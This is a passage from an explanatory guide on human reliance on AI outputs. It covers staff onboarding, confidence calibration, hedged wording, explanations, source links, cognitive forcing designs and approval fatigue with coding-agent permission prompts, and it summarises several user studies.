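| 5 minutes | Read a one-page card about the assistant |
| 20 minutes | Decide whether to use the draft on ten questions, with feedback after each |
| 5 minutes | Practise again, on new questions, any rule they got wrong |
| 20 minutes | Take a test of 20 new questions, with feedback only at the end |

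The card describes what the assistant can and can't see, gives the accuracy figures for both kinds of question, and states the rule: "If the customer has two policies that might apply, read both and write the answer yourself." It also includes a date and the model version, because an update can change where the assistant fails.

The ten practice questions mix ones the assistant gets right with ones it gets wrong from the start. Some come in pairs that differ in one detail. In one pair, a customer with only travel insurance asks about a stolen phone, and the draft is right. The same customer then also has home insurance, and the draft overlooks the home policy. The practice should include a question about one policy where the draft is wrong and a question about two where it is right, so that staff learn that the rule has exceptions. It should also include a question that staff often get wrong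 and the assistant gets right.

The test has ten right draft answers to questions about one policy and ten wrong draft answers to questions about two. To pass, a person must use at least eight of the right drafts and reject at least eight of the wrong ones, so anyone who accepts or rejects everything fails. Someone who accepts wrong drafts half the time has about a 5% chance of rejecting at least eight. With five wrong drafts and a pass mark of four, that chance would be 19%. Someone who accepts 10% of wrong drafts and 95% of right ones passes about 92% of the time, so people who have learned the rule rarely fail.

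Before staff leave, the trainer should remind them that the test contained far more errors than they will see at work, where about 8% of drafts are wrong. People also take more care in a test than on a busy afternoon. Passing shows that staff can apply the rule, but checking whether they apply it at work requires a sample of their real decisions.

### Signs that onboarding has failed

One bad sign is that staff reject far more drafts, both right and wrong. Suppose that before onboarding they used 95% of right drafts and 80% of wrong ones, and afterwards they use 70% and 55%. They accept fewer errors, but the gap between the two rates is still 15 points, so they are no better at telling right drafts from wrong ones. In 1,000 questions they now accept 21 fewer wrong drafts and reject 229 more right ones. For this reason, Lee suggests tracking the "reliance slope" after onboarding, which measures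 how much acceptance depends on whether the AI is correct.

When users reject correct AI drafts after onboarding, the usual causes are practice sessions with too many failures and rules that are too broad, such as "be careful with anything complicated". A follow-up session should concentrate on questions where the AI's draft was right and the user's own answer was wrong. Repeating the warning would lead users to reject even more correct drafts.

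Staff may also recite the rule and ignore it. A quiz alone won't reveal this, so the team should compare what staff say with the logs. Lee lists contradictions between rules and behaviour among the signs of a safety problem. If a person says she always reads both policies, but the logs show that she sent most of those drafts within twenty seconds, the team needs to find out why before training her again.

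The company can show her ten recent questions, with the customers' accounts, and ask only how many policies each one involves. If she often gets this wrong, she can't recognise the cases to which the rule applies, and the company should improve the description or the examples. If she gets it right, she knows when to apply the rule but has some reason not to follow it. For example, reading two policies may take ten minutes when her manager expects an answer every five. In that case the company has to change the target, because more onboarding would only teach her a rule she already knows.

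## Showing confidence, explanations and sources during use

Onboarding teaches users which kinds of cases the AI handles badly. To help them judge a particular output, a product can display the AI's confidence, an explanation of its answer, or links to its sources beside that output. A display is worth having if it leads users to accept more right outputs without accepting more wrong ones, or to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Some common displays fail this test because they make users accept more outputs of both kinds.

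### Checking the AI's confidence before displaying it

A confidence score is the AI's estimate of the probability that its output is right. If the estimate is accurate, users can compare it with the thresholds described earlier. For example, a contract reading was worth checking when its probability of being right was between 91.3% and 99.3%.

Confidence scores that are too high would lead the company to accept readings it should have checked, so the team first has to compare the scores with the AI's real accuracy. The team groups readings by confidence score and has reviewers mark each one right or wrong. If 150 of 200 readings scored at 90% are right, accuracy in that group is 75%, which is 15 points below the score. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

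| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| 50% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points too low |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |stated confidence − accuracy|)

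The weighted average gap here is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 points. The largest gap is among the answers users are most likely to accept without checking, which the average doesn't show, so the team should also check the gap in each group.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. The AI in the table is right on 67% of the 500 answers. If it displayed "67% sure" beside every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but users would learn nothing about which answers to check. A second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AI in the table has an AUC of about 0.59, counting ties as half. The team could correct the calibration by displaying 75% wherever the AI's score is 90%, but the AUC would not change.

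Calibration can also differ between kinds of cases. The insurance assistant was right on 97% of questions about one policy and 70% of those about two. A confidence score of 92% on every draft would almost exactly match its average accuracy but would be 22 points too high for questions about two policies.

Getting a confidence score from a chatbot is harder than getting one from a classifier, and Ibrahim and colleagues list reliably estimating a language model's uncertainty among the field's open problems. A team with access to the model's internal probabilities can use the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Otherwise, the team can prompt the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that stated confidence is less accurate than the internal probabilities.

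### How confidence labels change decisions

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested accurate and misleading confidence labels on 184 people. Participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

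On eight puzzles, the confidence label was a good guide, with high confidence on a right suggestion or low confidence on a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's suggestion. On seven others, the label was misleading, with high confidence on a wrong suggestion or low confidence on a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five suggestions had medium confidence.

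The misleading labels increased both kinds of reliance error. By a rough conversion of the paper's odds ratios, participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one about one time in eight when the label was low and almost one in three when it was high. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer more than four-fifths of the time when the label was low and a little over a third when it was high.

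A team that calibrates a real AI should expect a smaller benefit than the difference between 20 points and 2. The labels in the experiment were either always right or always wrong, but calibrated scores still include errors at high confidence. Among 1,000 answers correctly marked 95% sure, 50 are wrong, and the high score makes users more likely to accept them. The two sets of puzzles were also different and came in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Since every suggestion had a label, the experiment can't show how much better participants did than they would have without labels.

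Participants rated the AI's support as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 on a scale of 1 to 4) than when it was low (1.87). The label's accuracy made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A team that chooses a display by user ratings may therefore choose one that overstates the AI's confidence. Some researchers have proposed overstating confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, possibly because people don't interpret probabilities well. Correcting underreliance this way is risky because it also makes the AI's mistakes more persuasive.

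Fregosi and colleagues used labels instead of percentages because people interpret the same percentage differently. Even researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. Labels hide the number that users would compare with a threshold, but a team can solve this by basing the labels on the thresholds. The contract assistant could mark readings "accept", "check" or "reread", with cut-offs at 99.3% and 91.3%.

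### Uncertainty expressed in words

Chatbots can express uncertainty in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and were free to search the web. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth had no AI. The researchers adapted the AI answers from real ones that Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023, and half of them were wrong. One group saw only answers that expressed no doubt, while for the other two AI groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems".

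| | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" on half of its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" on half of its answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference compared with the AI without hedges. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy appeared to rise because participants accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

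People without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it. About 93% of their answers drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% among people who saw answers without hedges. Hedging seems to have restored some of this searching. In the first-person group, participants searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Participants in the first-person group got 75.7% right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, a difference that was not significant. The hedges may have made them more careful with the AI in general, which helps when half of its answers are wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cause unnecessary searches. Hedges would be useful there only if they appeared more often on wrong answers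 than on right ones.

The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, though the difference between 4% and 96% can't be. "I'm not sure" was also the most frequent of the hedges counted in the paper in chat models' output. If a model uses that phrase for answers that are 60% likely to be right, users may reject nearly all of them, including the right ones. A team should therefore choose a few fixed phrases, test how its own users respond to each, and keep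 the model from using others.

### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. In their first experiments, 122 people read questions with answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current models. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence score.

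The models' scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. People's calibration error was also much higher than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. The models' output evidently contained little of the information in their internal probabilities that could have helped users decide which answers to doubt.

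In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, even though these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A team that makes its assistant's answers longer should therefore expect users to trust them more, even if the answers are no better.

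The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's score. The wording would be "not sure" for scores below one cut-off, "sure" for scores above another, and "somewhat sure" in between. From the judgments they had already collected, they kept only those where the wording fit this rule. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the models' default explanations.

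This design is promising and needs few resources, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't run a new experiment in which every participant saw matched wording. People who learn that "sure" usually means right might respond to it more strongly than people who saw the phrases at random. The result is also about people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be right, and a better estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

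### Explanations can raise acceptance of right and wrong outputs

An explanation gives reasons for an output. It can be a marked area on a scan, a list of words that influenced a classification, or a paragraph that a chatbot writes after its answer. The chatbot's paragraph gives reasons to think the answer is right, but these may have little to do with how the model produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that many thought such paragraphs described how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

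Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks, including the law-school questions described earlier. The explanations didn't improve results, but they made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Earlier studies had found that explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone did better than both people alone and the best human-AI team, so anything that makes people accept more of its output will improve the results. Even an explanation with no useful content could have that effect. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes the user follow the AI ten percentage points more often, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right on 80 of the questions, the user gains eight right answers and loses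 two. If it is right on 50, the user gains five and loses five.

More information about a model can make its errors harder to catch. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 publications by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on this effect. People who saw more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, and the experimenters suggested information overload as the reason.

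Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If it matched the first exactly, the first would no longer be opaque and would need no explanation, so the two must differ somewhere, and users can't tell where. The authors would rather have experts test the AI's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

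Their argument is strongest for people who want to know how a model works. But someone deciding whether to accept an output needs evidence that the output is right, and an explanation can provide that evidence even if the model reached its answer some other way. For example, a worked proof is just as easy to check whether or not it matches the model's internal computation.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

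Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduce overreliance under some conditions. In five studies, 731 people looked for a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI. The researchers propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with the task or the explanation against the benefit of a correct answer, and simply rely on the AI when the effort isn't worth it. As this account predicts, task difficulty, explanation difficulty and pay all affected overreliance.

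Finding a route through a maze, for example, can take minutes, while following a route that someone has already drawn takes seconds and reveals any wall it crosses. An explanation that draws the route therefore makes checking much faster than doing the task. Checking a written description of the same route might take as long as finding a new one.

This difference can reconcile many of the results. A reader judging an argument for an answer to a law-school question has to do much of the reasoning that the question itself requires. Nobody can tell from the words marked in the hotel-review heatmap whether a guest really stayed at the hotel. Neither explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, so people had little reason to use it for checking. The same idea fits Sánchez's hypothesis that doctors gain more from a mark on an image than from a diagnosis in prose. But the idea is still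 an interpretation of older experiments, and few work tasks have answers as easy to check as a route through a maze.

The contract example shows how much the cost of a check can matter. The employee who bore only a tenth of the cost of errors accepted every reading because accepting one cost her $10 and checking it cost her $12.95. Suppose the assistant highlighted the sentence behind each reading, which cut the cost of her time per check from $10 to $4 without changing how many errors she caught. Checking would then cost her $6.95, so she would start to check without any extra pay or training. The company's cost per reading would fall from $100 to $24.95. A long explanation that took $40 of her time to assess would be useless, since a check that costs more than about $38 is never worthwhile in this example.

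The highlight could also backfire if she read only the marked sentence and missed an exception two lines below. The team should measure how many errors users catch with and without it, as well as how much time it saves.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Links to sources can make a factual answer easier to check. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked each of 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers generated Theta's text with GPT-4o and took its sources from the AI search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Theta was right half of the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

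| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy, Theta right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy if Theta were right 95% of the time | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

Without explanations or sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

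The last row of the table is a projection that assumes acceptance rates would stay the same with a more accurate chatbot. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, but sources and an explanation together would do better with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. At that accuracy, leaving out the explanation is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That ratio was 40 for the contract assistant and one half for the refund assistant, so the same company might show explanations in the refund assistant but not in the contract assistant.

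Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they hadn't. They spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 when they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference in accuracy may be partly because more careful people were more likely to click.

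Sources also make an answer look better to people who don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Only 26% wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer that came with both an explanation and sources, compared with 65% when it had neither.

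All of the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages with generally accurate information, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often attach sources that don't support their claims. Such links could raise users' confidence without giving them a way to check the answer. Before displaying sources, a team can have reviewers check whether the linked pages support a sample of claims. It should also link to the relevant passage rather than to a long document and, because so few people click, quote that passage next to the answer where it can. Kim and colleagues found weak evidence that people click less when there is an explanation to read, and they suggest placing sources above the explanation.

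Contradictions in an answer are another clue that it may be wrong. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered "yes" in one response, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

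The contradictions arose by accident and involved only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Seven in ten participants still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, which suggests that many either didn't notice or didn't care. Kim and colleagues propose software that detects and highlights contradictions. A team can also ask the model the same question several times and flag the answer if the responses disagree, which works even when each response is internally consistent. Editing the text to remove a contradiction would be a mistake unless someone also checks the answer, because the edit would hide a sign of a possible error without correcting it.

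### A comparison of six designs

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs for adding information to an AI's suggestions about meal planning for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of the designs. The AI was right about 77% of the time. After seeing only the suggestion, participants corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers on questions the AI got right, and gave up 94 of their 203 right answers on questions it got wrong.

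Two designs explained the suggestion, one in text and one by highlighting parts of an image. A third showed the AI's confidence beside an estimate of the participant's own. A fourth charted the AI's and the participant's past performance. The other two asked participants to reflect, one by having them rate their own confidence and guess the AI's, and the other by having them answer AI-generated questions.

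Displaying confidence is the only design that the paper consistently reports as improving accuracy (p = 0.004). The abstract also lists text explanations and performance charts as improving it, whereas the detailed results list visual explanations and describe the charts as borderline. The text and the table are also inconsistent about whether the charts or the AI's questions lowered trust. Each design had only 18 participants, and they always saw it last, so part of any improvement could come from seeing the question again. The paper gives some support for displaying confidence but is a poor basis for ranking the other five designs.

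### Choosing what to display

The choice of what to show users depends first on whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy near the threshold where users change their decision. Showing a confidence score that is too high there is worse than showing none. Next, if users can check an output with much less effort than doing the task themselves, the team should display whatever makes the check quickest, usually a passage from a source or a mark on the original document.

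How much detail users can use depends on their expertise. An expert can often find the flaw in an explanation, while a novice is more likely to judge it by how well it reads. Kim and colleagues note that users may miss even a contradiction if recognising it requires specialist knowledge. People with little practice in probability may also do better with a label that recommends an action than with a percentage.

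The table below combines these considerations. No experiment has tested it as a whole, and the evidence comes almost entirely from short studies. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies in their survey of 96 publications up to late 2022. Each cell is a first design for a team to test on its own users.

| Confidence matches accuracy? | Checking an output | What to show experts | What to show other users |
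|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Easy | Confidence score and supporting passage | "Use" or "check first" label and supporting passage |
| Yes | Hard | Confidence score and short answer, with reasons on request | The same labels, and a colleague to ask about doubtful outputs |
| No | Easy | Supporting passage without a score | Supporting passage without a score, and what to look for in it |
| No | Hard | Short answer and the AI's accuracy on this kind of case | One rule for every output, either to use it or to ask an expert, whichever costs less |

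The insurance assistant belongs in the third row. Its score is misleading on questions about two policies, but staff can compare a draft with the policy text in about a minute. The company should display the relevant passage from every policy the customer holds, above the draft. It should leave out the score until an audit shows that the score is lower on questions the assistant gets wrong.

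## Making users check before they accept

Information beside an output helps only people who look at it, and most participants in the experiment with source links didn't. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

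AI products can make users check an output before accepting it in four main ways. A product can ask users to answer before they see the output, so that they have a view of their own to compare with it. It can show the output only on request, which keeps the AI from influencing users when they feel sure but leaves their confident errors uncorrected. It can delay the output, which gives users time to form a guess but doesn't require them to. Or it can show the output at once but require a pause before users accept it, which gives them time to examine it after it has already shaped their view.

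### The experiment that made the case for forcing

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten choices, then replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

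Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these were also shown the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Each participant used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each, three of them with a wrong suggestion.

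| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong than people without the AI did. Accuracy over all questions did not change significantly, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. That loss is about five points, by a rough calculation from the averages.

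The loss matters more with a more accurate AI. If an AI were right 95% of the time and forcing had the same effects, then in 1,000 outputs users would accept 8 fewer wrong ones and reject nearly 50 more right ones. Forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output were at least about six times as bad as rejecting a right one, before counting users' time.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mostly correlational. Participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly in overreliance or ratings, so a team can't use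 this experiment to choose among them.

The researchers also split participants at the median of a short questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, to see who benefited. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the upper half and from 50% to 37% in the lower half, though the drop in the lower half was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard, and so could widen the gap between the two groups.

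This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The groups differed more on the complete replacement, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. The upper half, which seemed to gain most, also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while the lower half rated them about the same.

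### Two later experiments on answering first

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested the effect of answering first by itself. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using the student's grades, family background and tuition debts. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. Half the participants saw its prediction at once, and half answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. Some in each group also saw which three facts about the student best fitted the prediction.

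Spillner and colleagues report in their abstract that they found no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance. In their detailed results, however, people who answered first agreed with significantly more of the wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction at once, with odds about 1.6 times as high. If people who saw the prediction at once accepted half of the wrong ones, people who answered first would accept about 61%. The researchers suggest that participants who had put time into a first answer were more open to the AI's view afterwards. Explanations made no significant difference to overreliance.

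In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's judgment immediately on some pairs and had to press a key to see it on others, which they did only 26.5% of the time. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference wasn't significant. When they did ask, they tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they were undecided.

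The model could also rate how similar the two faces were. In one experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's judgment but on some pairs had to ask for the rating. They asked on 12.6% of those pairs, and when they did, they followed the AI less than usual, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked for the rating when they already doubted the AI, and that seeing it late didn't change their minds.

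In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone and saw the AI's judgment only if it contradicted theirs. The researchers report that this design reduced both overreliance and underreliance on the advice that people saw. But people who made the same mistake as the AI never saw any advice, so the comparison leaves them out. Converting the published shares into acceptance rates and including those people gives a different picture:

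| | Advice at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 94% | 96% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| of which had made the same mistake alone | not known | 26% |
| of which switched to the AI's answer | not known | 12% |

By this count, showing advice only on disagreement increased agreement with both right and wrong judgments. In 1,000 pairs, people would reject about 16 fewer right judgments and accept 7 more wrong ones, so the design is better unless accepting a wrong judgment is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one. Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice for high-risk uses such as passport control, where more scepticism is desirable. That may suit advice given on request, but the totals suggest that showing advice only on disagreement makes people less sceptical.

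### Why the results differ

The number of possible answers probably explains part of the disagreement. The meal experiment had about ten, so when a person and the AI were both wrong, the person's first answer would often differ from the AI's, and the person would notice the difference. With only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong always give the same answer. The AI then appears to confirm the mistake, so answering first gives no protection.

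The experiments also differed in how much the AI misled people without forcing. On the meals where the AI was wrong, 49% of people without it chose the right ingredient, compared with only 8% of those who saw its suggestion at once, so forcing had a lot of room to help. On the face pairs where the AI was wrong, people made mistakes about 26% of the time when working alone and 28% of the time when they saw its judgment at once, so asking them to answer first could hardly reduce their errors.

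How visible the AI's mistakes were may also matter, because extra thought doesn't help much if nothing in the case shows that the AI is wrong. Someone who looked carefully at the meal could see the bread that the AI had overlooked. In the university experiment, however, the researchers chose the wrong predictions at random, and the explanations listed only the facts that best fitted each prediction.

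Earlier results are mixed too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the effect of answering first unclear. It cites a large 2019 study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. They point out that if the AI is more accurate than its users, answering first could improve performance simply by making people agree with it more.

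A team can find out which situation it is in by recording users' first and final answers for a few weeks. If users often give up right answers after seeing the AI's, or do much better alone on the cases it gets wrong, answering first is worth testing. If most of the AI errors they accept are ones they would have made alone, they need another source of information, such as a second person or the original document. Answering first also takes longer, by an average of 2.6 minutes in the university experiment, or about ten seconds per student.

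### Adding friction only when it is likely to help

Forcing users to check takes time on every case but helps on few, so a product could do it selectively. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three ways of using estimates of how likely the user and the AI each were to be right. One of them changed the order of steps based on those estimates. Together, the three reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend keeping the strictest steps for the small share of cases where those steps would most improve the decision.

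*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used people's trust in the AI to decide when to intervene. Participants worked through 30 problems. Some answered school science questions with two options, while a group of doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. On each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

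That rating predicted whether they then accepted the AI's diagnosis. When their first answer differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

The researchers therefore added an explanation supporting the next answer if the user's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong if it was above 8. In a separate test, users with trust above 8 had to pause for ten seconds after seeing the answer, which reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking appeared before the answer, but it didn't reduce underreliance. The AI wasn't doing any extra thinking, so a real product shouldn't use such a message anyway.

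Srinivasan and Thomason report that their method reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. That figure comes from supporting explanations, which reduced it by 9% to 38% across three results, measured only when trust was low and the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Opposing explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The effect over a whole session was smaller, because the AI behaved normally whenever trust was between 5 and 8.

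The measure itself is unusual. It adds the share of right answers that users rejected to the share of wrong answers they accepted, so it can exceed 100%, and it ignores how often the AI is right or wrong. The results for a real language model, Llama-3.1-8b, are easier to interpret because the paper gives the rates for each error:

| Science questions with Llama | No intervention | Explanations matched to trust |
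|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both errors, low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum fell by 15 percentage points, or 18% of its original value. Each condition had only 30 people, and those who often reported extreme trust contributed more decisions than others. Users who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of its benefit may have come from the wait.

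Timing seems to matter. Explanations helped less when shown on every problem than when shown only at moments of extreme trust, and supporting explanations shown every time lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw explanations every time saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

Few products can ask for a trust rating after every decision or tell users at once whether they were right, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. None of their five methods scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A method that missed half of the moments of low trust, and whose alarms were false half the time, would score 0.5.

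As the researchers acknowledge, high trust isn't always a mistake. If an AI is right 95% of the time, most users may reasonably rate their trust at 9, and a rule that slows down everyone above 8 would slow down nearly everyone. Until someone finds a better way to estimate trust, a team can more easily add friction based on the AI's confidence, if that confidence is accurate, and on how serious a mistake would be. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking users for their own answer first only when the AI's confidence is low.

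### Why approval prompts become automatic clicks

Many AI agents ask for permission before they edit files, send messages or make payments. These prompts make users pause before accepting an action, perhaps a hundred times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

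According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, and so would someone who rejected 3% at random. To tell the two apart, a team needs to know how often users approve requests they should reject.

Still, reading every prompt is often a poor use of time. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, needs 15 seconds to read each one, and one in 1,000 is for a harmful action. She spends 25 minutes a day reading and sees one harmful request every ten working days, on average, so finding each one takes more than four hours. For all the other prompts, approving without reading has the same result as reading first, so she learns not to read. If the agent asked only about the five riskiest actions each day,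 she could take a full minute on each and spend only 50 minutes in ten days. She would catch nearly as much harm if those five included most of the harmful requests.

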